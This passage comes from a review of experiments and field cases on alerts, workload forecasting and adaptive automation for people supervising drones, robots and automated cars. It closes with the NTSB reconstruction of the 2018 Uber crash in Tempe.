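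High workload here means the pilot was inspecting an image when the failure occurred. As the theory predicts, pilots whose system mostly missed failures still looked at the gauges quickly when an alert sounded. Pilots who expected false alarms took about as long to look as pilots with no alerts, and then took roughly another seven seconds to respond, apparently because they were checking whether the alert was true.

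Pilots with the miss-prone system watched the gauges more. They also seemed to find fewer objects on the ground, though the evidence for this was weak (p = .10). The system prone to false alarms caught nine failures out of ten, but its pilots still spent about as much time on the gauges as pilots without alerts, so they also gained little when it was silent.

Judging from the test statistics, most analyses included only about 30 pilots, or seven or eight per group. Three false alarms seem too few to explain such slow responses, so the warning that pilots received beforehand may have mattered more than their experience of the false alarms. Operators who discover false alarms gradually might behave differently.

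Dixon and Wickens found a similar pattern in an earlier drone experiment (2006). More misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms appeared to affect both reliance and compliance. However, pilots encountered only two or three errors of the main type, and the measure of their other work was too insensitive to support a firm conclusion.

### A test with many more errors

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) replaced the drone simulation with two simpler tasks to get a clearer answer. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge went outside its permitted range, and the student had to press a button. A voice announced these failures to three of the four groups.

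One aid was perfect. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid announced only eight failures and gave no false alarms. Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 for the perfect aid and 0.37 for the miss-prone one. They were slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds to notice the same failures. Yet they responded to 93% of true alerts, so they weren't ignoring the voice. They accepted only 35% of false alarms, which also suggests they usually checked the gauge first.

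The false-alarm group also did worse on the joystick task before any alert sounded, even though their aid never missed a failure and they should have been able to ignore the gauge until the voice spoke. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with about 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. The miss-prone group averaged 182, which was not significantly different from the false-alarm group. False alarms harmed responses to the gauge more than misses did, but the experiment doesn't establish that they harmed the joystick task more.

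Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole aid, even when it gives no alert. They also consider whether students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert, but doubt it because responses were slower. This explanation is hard to dismiss, because the false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Looking early was therefore a sensible way to prepare. A drone operator who gets an alert every minute or so, about any of five drones, has less reason to look early. Still, Dixon and colleagues report that Levinthal and Wickens found similar effects in 2005 with people supervising two or four simulated drones.

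Studies disagree on whether more false alarms hurt operators' performance on other tasks. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots did a tracking task while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. The alerts were about 75% reliable. False alarms and misses were equally common in the first experiment, and there were four false alarms for every miss in the second. Pilots complied with the alerts less in the second experiment, but their tracking improved, as Meyer's theory predicts. In a doctoral dissertation, however, Colcombe found that more false alarms made tracking and memory worse.

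The proportion of false alerts may explain part of the disagreement. In Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, 16 of the 58 simple on-off alerts (28%) were false, compared with 44% for Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid. People may keep trusting that no alert means no problem until false alarms become very common. But Wickens and Colcombe varied the threshold between two separate experiments, so other differences between those experiments may also have contributed. The loss of compliance is the more consistent finding.

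### Why 70% reliability is not a design rule

An unreliable aid can be worse than no aid. In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon plotted each aid's improvement over unaided performance against its reliability, and the line they fitted crossed from benefit to harm at about 70% reliability. Wickens and Colcombe put the crossover at around 75%, and add that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

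A fitted line averages over different tasks, and the crossover can shift within a single experiment. When the student pilots with one drone weren't busy with an image, both 60% reliable systems helped. The pilots detected every failure with or without alerts, but responded in about three seconds with the imperfect alerts and seven without. When they were busy, the same systems made them detect fewer failures and respond more slowly. A designer who applied the 70% rule would reject alerts that were useful in quiet periods. Testing the alerts only in quiet periods would be worse, because it would miss the harm they do when the operator is busy.

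Reliability also combines two types of error, misses and false alarms, that have different effects. Dixon and colleagues' two imperfect aids were both 60% reliable, but students responded to true alerts more than four times as fast with the one that never gave false alarms. Studies also calculate reliability differently. Dixon and colleagues counted correct silences as successes, a method by which a system can score well just by staying silent. The drone experiment seems to have subtracted four errors from ten failures. Neither percentage shows how many of the alerts are needed, which also depends on the base rate.

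An aid that is well above 70% accurate doesn't guarantee a large benefit either. McCarley (2020) had people do a simple detection task with an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if its threshold was unbiased. They used its advice so poorly that their results were close to those of the least efficient strategy in the comparison. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements much more efficiently. An aid's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a person will perform with it.

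### Do unnecessary alerts have the same effect?

The false alarms in these experiments were plainly wrong, because the voice announced a failure when the gauge was normal. Unnecessary alerts, by contrast, are about real threats. The argument for predictive alerts is stronger if unnecessary alerts also make people respond less.

None of the Illinois experiments compared needed alerts with unnecessary ones, but their results offer indirect evidence. Students with no aid detected failures about as well as those with a perfect aid, so most of the perfect aid's 40 alerts must have been unnecessary for detection. Students still responded to 96% of the aid's alerts, and did so quickly. The alerts saved time, which may be why they remained useful.

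The experiments on early and late alerts also show no sign of such an effect, either in students using RESCHU who got an alert for every threat or in drivers who got many graded warnings. However, both groups used the systems only briefly.

RESCHU also provides some evidence that false alarms do less harm when the operator can see the reason for them. By the earlier estimate, about 44% of its hazard-triggered alerts were false, the same share as in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Yet students looked at the threatened drone, its hazard or its target after 90% of alerts. However, if they steered away immediately, they would never have learned that an alert was false.

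No experiment described here shows that true but unnecessary alerts weaken operators' responses the way false alarms do. A direct test would give one group false alarms, another the same number of true but unnecessary alerts, and a third only necessary alerts, then compare how quickly each group responds to a new threat.

### Alerts graded by likelihood

Designers can make an alert show how likely the danger is instead of choosing a single threshold. The operator could then respond at once to a strong alert and finish other work before checking a weak one. In the two-stage alerts discussed earlier, the second stage depends instead on the time left or on the operator's failure to act.

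Wickens and Colcombe compared ordinary alerts with a three-level version. A red border or the words "conflict conflict" signalled a likely collision course, and an amber border or "traffic traffic" signalled a possible one. The extra level brought no overall benefit. In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, it sped up responses when the tracking task was easy but slowed them when it was hard.

The middle alert level may not have been informative enough to help pilots. In the first experiment, ten of its 21 alerts were for real conflicts, so pilots still had to check for themselves. The three-level version also gave 58 alerts, compared with 46 for the ordinary version, although it covered slightly more aircraft.

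Older evidence on graded alerts is more favourable. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and colleagues found in 1988 that graded alerts improved performance on the alerted task when a simultaneous tracking task was hard. Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite. St. John and Manes found in 2002 that graded alerts made a visual search more accurate, but their participants had no second task. In a dissertation, Colcombe found that grading didn't make up for the harm done by a lower threshold. McCarley's aid also displayed its level of certainty, and people still used it inefficiently.

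A graded predictive alert could be harder to interpret than a graded collision warning because its level would depend both on whether the hazard will stay in place and on whether the operator is likely to overlook it. An operator already planning a course change might reasonably disregard a strong alert based on their earlier failure to look at the map.

### Continuous sound and vibration

Another way to avoid a single threshold is to use a signal that changes with the drone's situation. *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Graham and Cummings, 2007) tested continuous sound with 44 military participants and analysed data from 39. Each participant supervised one simulated drone in one session and four in another, and the total number of problems was the same in both. Wind sometimes pushed a drone off course or made it late for a target.

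For course deviations, participants heard either a single beep when the drone had left its course or a continuous sound that changed as the drone drifted further away. Those who heard the continuous sound corrected the course significantly faster (p = .01), whether they had one drone or four. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the pattern in their results. The test also favored the continuous sound, because the beep lasted about 8 milliseconds and the continuous sound gave information before the beep was due.

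The continuous sound also seems to have drowned out other alerts. Participants who heard it for course deviations and a single beep for late arrivals responded to late arrivals more slowly than any other group. Participants with continuous sounds for both problems didn't have this delay, probably because the late-arrival sound continued until they acted. In a control room with radio traffic and several alarms, an alert that works well alone could therefore make the whole system worse.

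Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008), in *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, tried to avoid this problem by using touch. Thirteen people, mostly members of the researchers' own laboratory, wore a wristband that vibrated for course deviations and a vest that inflated for late arrivals. The wristband had two versions: a continuous one that buzzed more strongly and more often as a drone drifted, and a threshold one that buzzed only when the deviation reached ten degrees. The vest either stayed inflated until the participant acted or inflated for two seconds.

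Participants corrected course deviations 2.46 seconds faster with continuous vibration (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.70). They responded to late arrivals 1.74 seconds faster with the brief inflation (0.30 to 3.18). Donmez and colleagues conclude that continuous signals suit gradual changes and brief ones suit sudden events.

The result for late arrivals depends on excluding five very slow responses of 34 to 42 seconds, four of them from the brief-inflation condition. The researchers had reasons to suspect that the vest was at fault in most of these cases, but including all five would add about three seconds to that condition's average and less than one to the other's, which would eliminate the advantage. The wristband result doesn't depend on such exclusions, though the continuous signal began earlier there too.

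Participants' preferences didn't match what helped them. Most preferred the threshold wristband, and some believed the constant buzzing slowed them down, although it made participants faster on average. In the sound experiment, many participants, including Air Force pilots, objected to continuous noise for hours every day. Neither experiment found a significant difference in workload ratings or in responses to radio calls. But an operator who dislikes a signal may turn it off, and sessions of around half an hour are too short to show how often that would happen.

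Neither experiment included a condition without alerts or measured damage prevented, and neither tested how people respond to false alarms. A continuous signal can still produce unneeded alerts, since the wristband also buzzed for small deviations that required no action. Several participants suggested a wristband that stays still until the drone passes a threshold, then buzzes harder as the drone drifts further. Donmez and colleagues think this might keep the benefit while making the device easier to accept, but they didn't test it.

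## Experiments on other responses to predicted overload

Breslow and colleagues used their predictions to trigger alerts, which halved the damage rate. Software that predicts an operator will fall behind could also show the busy period in advance, recommend which vehicle to attend to next, take over one of the operator's tasks, or postpone work that can wait.

Moving a deadline or removing a task gives the operator more time, which an alert does not, so it could save a drone that the operator would otherwise reach too late. But these responses require more of the operator or the software than an alert does, and in some experiments they did not help.

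### Forecasts of busy periods

The strike-mission experiment from which Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times was also a test of forecasts. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give the full account. The four drones had to fire at targets within set time windows and sometimes check the damage afterwards. Three of the 12 operators used each of four kinds of decision support:

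- Manual: a table of deadlines and expected arrival times.
- Passive: the same information as a coloured timeline of the next 15 minutes.
- Active: the timeline, plus a forecast of busy periods and suggested remedies.
- Super active: the timeline, with the computer arming and firing unless the operator objected.

The forecast was based on the schedule, with no measure of how the operator was doing. When several drones were due to be arming, firing or checking damage at once, the software dimmed the rest of the timeline and suggested a later deadline for one target. The operator could request that delay, which wasn't always granted, or find another solution, such as dropping a target.

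Operators with the forecast had the lowest scores in the harder session, significantly lower than the scores of those with the most automated version (p = .032). In the easier session, the four groups didn't differ significantly, and the overall effect of the type of support was only marginal (p = .076). Comparing the forecast with the plain timeline would best isolate the forecast's effect, but the researchers report no significant difference in score between those two groups. With three people per group, one confused operator could have greatly lowered the forecast group's average.

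The forecast's one benefit was that drones spent less time waiting for the operator to decide on and give a command than with the table (p = .002) or the plain timeline (p = .006). But in the harder session, queues were longer with the forecast than with the automated version (p = .009), and so were waits caused by lost awareness (p = .046).

Mitchell and colleagues watched the sessions and attributed the poor scores to operators trying to perfect the whole schedule. Operators repeatedly requested the same delay while other drones needed their attention, even when the deadline was so close that approval was unlikely. Approved delays often disrupted arrival times at later targets. Many operators also watched the timeline so closely that they rarely looked at the map, and flew drones straight through threat areas.

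This explanation is plausible but untested. People with the plain timeline also neglected the map, so the forecast can't be the only cause. Operators who saw the forecast also saw the suggested delays, so we can't tell which of them did the harm. Operators with the table requested delays only when they were about to miss a deadline, never to relieve a busy period, and their scores were about average.

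A forecast of a busy period is much harder to act on than an alert about one threat. A RESCHU alert concerns one drone and one hazard, usually less than a minute away. The remedy is obvious, and the flashing stops once the operator applies it. A busy period involves several drones and may be many minutes away. Suppose drones 1 and 2 are both due to fire at 12:10. If the operator moves drone 2's deadline to 12:11, it conflicts with drone 3's, and delaying drone 3 makes it late for its next target. Each change can create a new busy period, so it is hard to know when to stop. Even the software's own suggestions, which always removed the conflict in question, sometimes created another.

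The forecast also addressed only a small part of the problem. Spreading out the work shortens queues, but queues caused only 5% of waiting in the easier session and 11% in the harder one, far less than lost awareness did. Forecasts may be more useful in jobs where queues are the main cause of delay. Mitchell and colleagues think the poor result may be specific to their design, which set no limit on the number of highlighted periods and didn't show how uncertain the predictions were. A better design might show only the next busy period.

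Some overloaded operators coped by giving up on a drone. One left a drone circling for over seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets, but he kept two others close to their planned routes. Another tried to manage all four and missed deadlines across the fleet. When he stopped sending one drone to targets, he did much better with the other three. These are only two sessions, but they suggest that operators may need advice on which drones to neglect, in addition to alerts about what needs their attention.

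### Computing where the operator should attend

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010) tried to calculate which robot an operator should deal with at each moment. Their simulation, RESCU, involves a different task from the similarly named RESCHU. Robots have eight minutes to fetch objects from a building laid out as a maze. The operator sends them in, locates a city on a map before each pick-up (a substitute for studying camera images), and tries to get them out before time runs out. The score is the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside.

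In a first study, 16 people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight robots. The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while losses kept rising with team size. Operators with eight robots could have left two idle and done as well as with six, but only three people used fewer robots than they had.

The researchers used the records of these sessions to build a simulation with four parts:

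- how a robot's state changes while the operator attends to it
- how its state changes while the operator neglects it
- how long the operator takes to choose a robot
- which robot the operator chooses

The researchers kept the first three parts as measured and looked for a better way to choose. Each strategy ranked four kinds of robot that might need attention, such as those without a task and those ready to pick something up, with a separate ranking for each minute. Four kinds can be ranked in 24 ways, so there are 24^8, or about 110 billion, possible strategies for eight minutes. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates. According to the simulation, the strategy they found would raise the score with eight robots by nearly three points.

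Twelve new people then supervised eight robots in three modes. In manual mode they chose robots themselves, in guided mode the software highlighted the robots it recommended, and in automatic mode they pressed "Next" and the software chose. Scores didn't differ significantly between modes (p = .609), and the average was lowest in automatic mode. However, the test wasn't very sensitive. Its degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers treated the 36 sessions as coming from 36 different people, instead of comparing each person's scores across the modes.

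Between the studies, the researchers had upgraded the computer, which made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. Operators now needed 15 seconds to find a city instead of 20, which improved scores so much that the model's original predictions no longer applied.

The guidance itself caused the other change, longer interactions. Operators in automatic mode spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than operators in the first study, apparently because they had to work out the situation of a robot they hadn't chosen. After the researchers corrected for the faster searches, the model still overestimated the number of objects collected. Its predictions matched the results only when the researchers also entered the longer interaction times, which a designer wouldn't know in advance.

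The recommended strategy was more robust than the predicted score. The simulation still found no better strategy with the faster searches, though its results indicated that operators much faster or slower than average should use a different one. The overload model could fail in a similar way if a new screen layout changed how many fixations operators make without changing how often they miss a hazard. The alerts would then come too early or too late.

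Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model's predictions should guide operators' choices without determining them, so that people can use their own judgement when the model is wrong. Eight of the 12 participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least, although they rated their workload lower in it. Participants' choices matched the recommendations about 60% of the time in guided mode, compared with 50% in manual mode, where the recommendations were hidden. Several said that the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed, so it partly worked as an alert.

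However, the scores don't show that guidance was better than no guidance. Manual mode may have been hard to improve on because it already displayed messages about which robots needed a task or help with a pick-up. The main reasons for guiding operators are therefore their preferences and how easily the model went wrong.

### Showing operators what they have neglected

A system can recommend where to look without a model of the task. *EyeFrame* (2015), by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes an aid that records where the user has looked. It draws a red frame around the part of the screen that the user has neglected longest, and a paler frame around the second most neglected part. The aid counts a part as seen once the user has looked at it continuously for about a third of a second.

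The researchers tested it with a game in which each robot wanders around its own floor of a burning building, rescuing any people and puppies it bumps into. Players score more by steering the robots directly to the people and puppies. Players began with four floors on the screen and got another every 150 seconds, up to ten. The analysis included 42 players in three groups, which saw the helpful frames, frames in random places, or no frames.

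At seven or more floors, players with helpful frames scored about one standard deviation higher than the others, so the average player with the aid did better than roughly 84% of players without it. They also responded faster and spread their attention more evenly, while the other groups favoured the middle of the screen. Random red frames slightly reduced scores, so the benefit came from the information the helpful frames gave.

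The researchers treat two averages as significantly different whenever their standard-error bars don't overlap. This test is too lenient, because bars that barely avoid overlapping correspond to a t value of only about 1.4. The main result doesn't depend on this test, because a difference of one standard deviation between groups of 14 gives a t value of about 2.6 (p ≈ .01).

The claim that the aid reduced mental effort is weaker. Players' pupils were smaller with helpful frames than with random ones, but not significantly different from those of players with no frames. The random frames may have been tiring to ignore. Everyone went from four floors to ten in the same order, so players had more practice with the frames by the time they reached seven, which may explain part of the benefit.

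The game suits this aid well because all floors matter equally, and the longer a player has been away from one, the more likely it is that someone there needs rescuing. In RESCHU, the drone in most danger may be one the operator looked at two seconds ago, just before a hazard jumped in front of it, and the frames would point to other drones.

The experiment also had no group whose frames moved through the floors in a fixed order. A fixed order would have needed no eye tracker and might have worked nearly as well. The researchers have since built a version that tracks the mouse instead of the eyes.

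### Automation that takes over a task

Taking work away can help even when the operator has noticed every problem. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested this with 16 young adults who supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot. In each five-minute mission, participants had to identify 20 targets seen by the drone, help the robot whenever it stopped, and respond to their own call sign on the radio. They also had to press the space bar if they noticed an icon move on the map.

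In the static version, software always took over identifying the targets halfway through. In the adaptive version, it did so only if the participant had noticed too few of the first four icon movements, with the threshold set at 50%. The adaptive version therefore responded to poor performance that had already occurred, not to a prediction.

| | No automation | Static automation | Adaptive automation |
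|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, whole mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation were significantly better than none on all three measures. Adaptive automation also beat static automation on icon movements and workload, but the difference on the questions wasn't significant. The paper reports adaptive automation's advantage over static in noticing icon movements as 54% in one place and 34% in another, while the advantage calculated from the averages is about 35%.

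The source of this advantage is unclear, because the two versions did nearly the same thing. The 16 participants flew 64 missions with the adaptive version, and in 60 of them the software took over at the same point and in the same way as in the static version. The results were also the same when Parasuraman and colleagues excluded the participants for whom it didn't take over. Chance or an unreported difference between the conditions could therefore explain the advantage. The experiment gives good evidence that removing a task helps people notice more, but little evidence that it matters when or for whom the software removes it.

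The trigger would also be hard to use in a real control room, where operators don't press a key each time they notice something. The overload model could instead use gaze and the drones' courses to trigger a response, perhaps before the operator had missed anything, but none of these experiments tried that.

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested 16 other people without automation. They noticed 35% of icon movements that occurred while they were identifying targets, but only 13% of those that occurred when the robot stopped and its status bar began to flash. The flash may have hidden the movement, or participants may have been busy switching to the robot. Either way, an alert about one drone could cause an operator to miss a change affecting another. Automation that takes over a task must also send the operator a message, but it leaves the operator with less to do afterwards.

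Operators may supervise automated tasks too little. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, the version that armed and fired by itself had the best scores, but some operators failed to stop it from firing at targets that headquarters had cancelled. The researchers suspect complacency, but the evidence is weak because there were only eight such strikes in the experiment. Firing by hand didn't reliably prevent them. Of all the versions, operators made this mistake most often with the table and least often with the plain timeline or the forecast.

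*Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation’s Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three studies in which workload stayed higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. Each study had 40 participants and used a NASA multitasking simulation. Rowan argues that designers should include this effect in their workload models, and also discusses the problem of operators not knowing which mode the system is in.

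Software that switched automation on and off at every brief peak in workload could make overload worse, because switching takes effort. Suppose a takeover by the automation saves the operator 20 seconds of work per minute, but each switch adds 15 seconds. Switching on and off again adds 30 seconds, so a takeover shorter than 90 seconds adds more work than it saves. Parasuraman and colleagues avoided this problem by switching at most once per mission and leaving the automation on.

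### Holding back work when the operator is busy

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose giving people less AI output to review when they are busier. Their example is a submarine technician who runs the combat systems and also monitors the security of a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system flags suspicious events and writes out its reasoning for the technician to check. It produces far more than anyone can read, and many of its warnings concern harmless faults, so the technician may learn to ignore them all.

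The proposed software would estimate workload from data the submarine already records, without an eye tracker or body sensors. For example, it would rate workload as high when the crew is tracking more than 15 other vessels or has made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. It would separately estimate how exposed the network is to attack, mainly from whether outside communications are active. For each event, it would then choose between four actions:

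- let the AI handle the event and keep a record
- ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning
- ask the technician to check all of the reasoning
- send the case to specialists ashore, if the submarine can communicate

During a routine communications period, workload is low and exposure is high, so the technician would see more events. While the crew is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection, the software would hold back less important events.

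This is almost the reverse of a predictive alert, which becomes more likely as the operator falls behind. In the decision rule for alerts, a heavy workload raises p, the probability of damage without an alert, which is a reason to interrupt. But it also raises c, the harm from an unneeded interruption, and may lower r(t), the chance that the alert works. Holding back a warning about outdated printer software makes sense because D is small and the matter isn't urgent, but a drone twenty seconds from a hazard needs immediate attention, and the operator may be the only person who can save it.

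The software could hide a real attack at the worst moment. Conklin and colleagues want it to store every event it handles alone so that people can audit its decisions. They also want it to send the technician some routine cases at intervals, so that the technician doesn't start approving everything automatically. The researchers exclude some possible signs of workload, such as how fast the display changes, partly because an attacker might be able to manipulate them.

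The researchers report no test with operators and describe their central claim as a hypothesis. Their workload rules are provisional and need calibration against records of how well people review the AI's output. In a test, the submarine's data would have to predict review mistakes better than the AI's own confidence does. If they don't, the researchers accept that estimating workload this way adds nothing to existing methods, which select cases for review by risk alone.

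## Evidence from operations and accidents

Testing whether predictive alerts prevent damage in real work requires damage rates from a deployed system, ideally from similar operators with and without the alerts. The field evidence described here contains no such rates. It consists of workload measurements from people who supervise dozens of robots or drones, investigators' almost moment-by-moment reconstruction of a fatal crash, and records of how air traffic controllers and drivers respond to simpler alerts.

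### One commander and more than 100 robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied a November 2021 field exercise at an army training site, the last in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two trained commanders took turns directing a mixed swarm of drones and ground robots through a mock town. According to ZME Science, their shifts lasted 1.5 to 3 hours a day, and the largest mission involved 110 drones, 30 ground vehicles and up to 50 additional vehicles.

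The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and typically gave orders to groups of robots. When the order was to watch the outside of a building, for example, software could pick nearby robots with the right equipment. The robots planned their own routes and could replace each other when batteries ran low. This automation removes much of the work that keeps a RESCHU operator busy.

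An algorithm estimated the commander's workload, mostly from sensor data. Adams and colleagues write that the estimates frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates were above it. Short episodes could explain both, and Adams told Oregon State University (2024) that they lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". In a three-hour shift, 3.2% of the time is just under six minutes.

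In a few minutes, a commander could still miss several threats like those in RESCHU, which typically develop in less than a minute. ZME Science also reports that the commander was often overloaded by having to devise new tactics or reconsider assignments, rather than by the number of robots. If those are also the moments when a mission is going wrong, a low average understates the risk.

Overload here means a high score from an algorithm, not a failure to act in time. The commanders completed their missions, but a mission can succeed even if the commander overlooks some threats. Mock explosives and enemies could disable a robot until it reached a "medic", and a swarm of 100 can complete a mission after losing a few. To connect the scores with damage, researchers would have to compare how many robots the swarm lost in overloaded and normal minutes. That comparison still wouldn't show how many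 losses a predictive alert would have prevented. The commanders already had some alerts, because the interface played sounds when the swarm detected a hazard or lost a vehicle.

The ratio of one person to 100 robots can also leave out other staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes field experiments in the same DARPA programme, divides the human work among five roles. The commander plans the mission but doesn't directly command the swarm. The team also includes a swarm operator, a "swarm health engineer" and people in the field.

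### Wing's delivery pilots

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, had seven pilots from the drone-delivery company Wing supervise a simulated fleet around Dallas and Fort Worth. They analysed the results of only six, because the simulator had the wrong settings for the other. Wing's drones make deliveries by themselves, while the pilot watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather and can pause the system so that no more drones take off.

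Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions, the first with around 30 drones in the air and the second with an average of 76 and a maximum of 96. On a scale where 60 or more counts as overload, estimated workload averaged about 29 in both sessions. A planning model had predicted workloads of 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger one.

The model calculated the workload of monitoring n drones as

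workload = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where a is the workload of monitoring one drone. By this formula, 76 drones are only about 18% more work than 29. The model's main error therefore wasn't how much work it added for extra drones, since its prediction for the small fleet was already far too high. Adams and colleagues blame the limits of the modelling software and the lack of accurate workload models for this kind of job. If a designer had used these predictions to trigger alerts, pilots who weren't overloaded would have received them almost constantly.

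The researchers overstate their results when they claim to "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones makes pilots perform worse. All six pilots supervised the larger fleet in their second session, and many said their workload felt higher at the start because they didn't know what to expect. Practice could therefore have hidden a moderate increase in workload from the extra drones. A large increase seems unlikely, since no estimate came close to the overload threshold.

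Near the end of each session, however, a text panel changed to show weather bad enough to require a pause. In the first session, four of the six pilots hadn't responded correctly after about two minutes, and three still hadn't after nearly six. Adams and colleagues think the pilots who failed to pause probably hadn't noticed the change. Average workload was about 28 during this part of the session, so overload doesn't explain the delay.

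An alert triggered by high workload would not have sounded. A chime whenever the reported weather worsened might have been enough, and it would have needed no model of the pilot. Routine weather reports come about once an hour, so such a chime would rarely interrupt anyone. Here a hazard-triggered alert looks better than a predictive one, although the researchers tested neither. The weather panel was a makeshift replacement for the tools Wing's pilots normally use, so pilots may notice bad weather sooner in real operations.

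### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

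| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hasn't detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her, but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Treats her as a stationary object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
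| 1.2 | Recognises a collision course and starts a one-second delay | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system took 4.4 seconds to recognise any danger, which used up most of the warning time. Each time it changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't tell that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. A lower alert threshold might not have helped during those 4.4 seconds, because alerts depend on the system's predictions, which placed her outside the car's path for most of that time.

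Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay for cases where avoiding a collision would take very hard or sudden braking. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator got no alert when the delay began. Once it ended, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently.

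Uber's design delayed both the braking and the audible alert until the same moment. The alert should have had a lower threshold, because a false alarm is much worse when it makes the car brake hard than when it only makes a noise. But sounding the alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have made little difference, because the operator looked up about a second before impact anyway. In the driving experiment by Lee, McGehee and colleagues, drivers took around a second just to lift their foot off the accelerator after a warning.

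### How much an earlier warning could have helped

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash and found that its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact.

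The car's speed when it reached the pedestrian would then have depended on how quickly the operator braked. The police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation, if the car had held 44 miles an hour until the operator braked fully, it would have reached her at about 13 miles an hour with braking 1.5 seconds after the warning, or about 32 with braking after 2 seconds. In both cases, it would have arrived slightly later, which might have given her time to get out of its path.

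Volvo's automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. The company simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and the car avoided her in 17 of them without any action by the operator. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. These results may be too optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that automatic action can prevent damage when a person has too little time to respond to an alert.

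Uber later removed the delay and kept Volvo's safety systems switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian.

### Inattention is a different problem from overload

The operator in Tempe was supervising one car and had no other urgent work. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

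Automating one of her tasks wouldn't have solved this problem, and a workload meter probably wouldn't have detected it. The overload model would have left 1.2 seconds because, although it uses gaze, it starts timing only when the software identifies a threat.

An attention alert doesn't need to detect a threat. A chime that sounded whenever the operator looked down for three seconds would have gone off about three seconds before the crash, half a second earlier than Volvo's warning, and several times in the preceding minutes. She might have responded to the earlier chimes by putting the phone away, or by learning to glance up briefly and then go back to it.

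It matters what happens after an alert. Before the crash, Uber's cars had a camera facing the operator, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed those of the operator involved in the crash. Uber later installed a system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The company also put a second employee back in each car, a practice it had dropped about five months before the crash.

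A distracted operator has time to watch the system but isn't doing so, unlike an overloaded operator, who may want to act but have no time. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. More automation can relieve overload, but it may also make this kind of inattention more likely by making trouble rarer.

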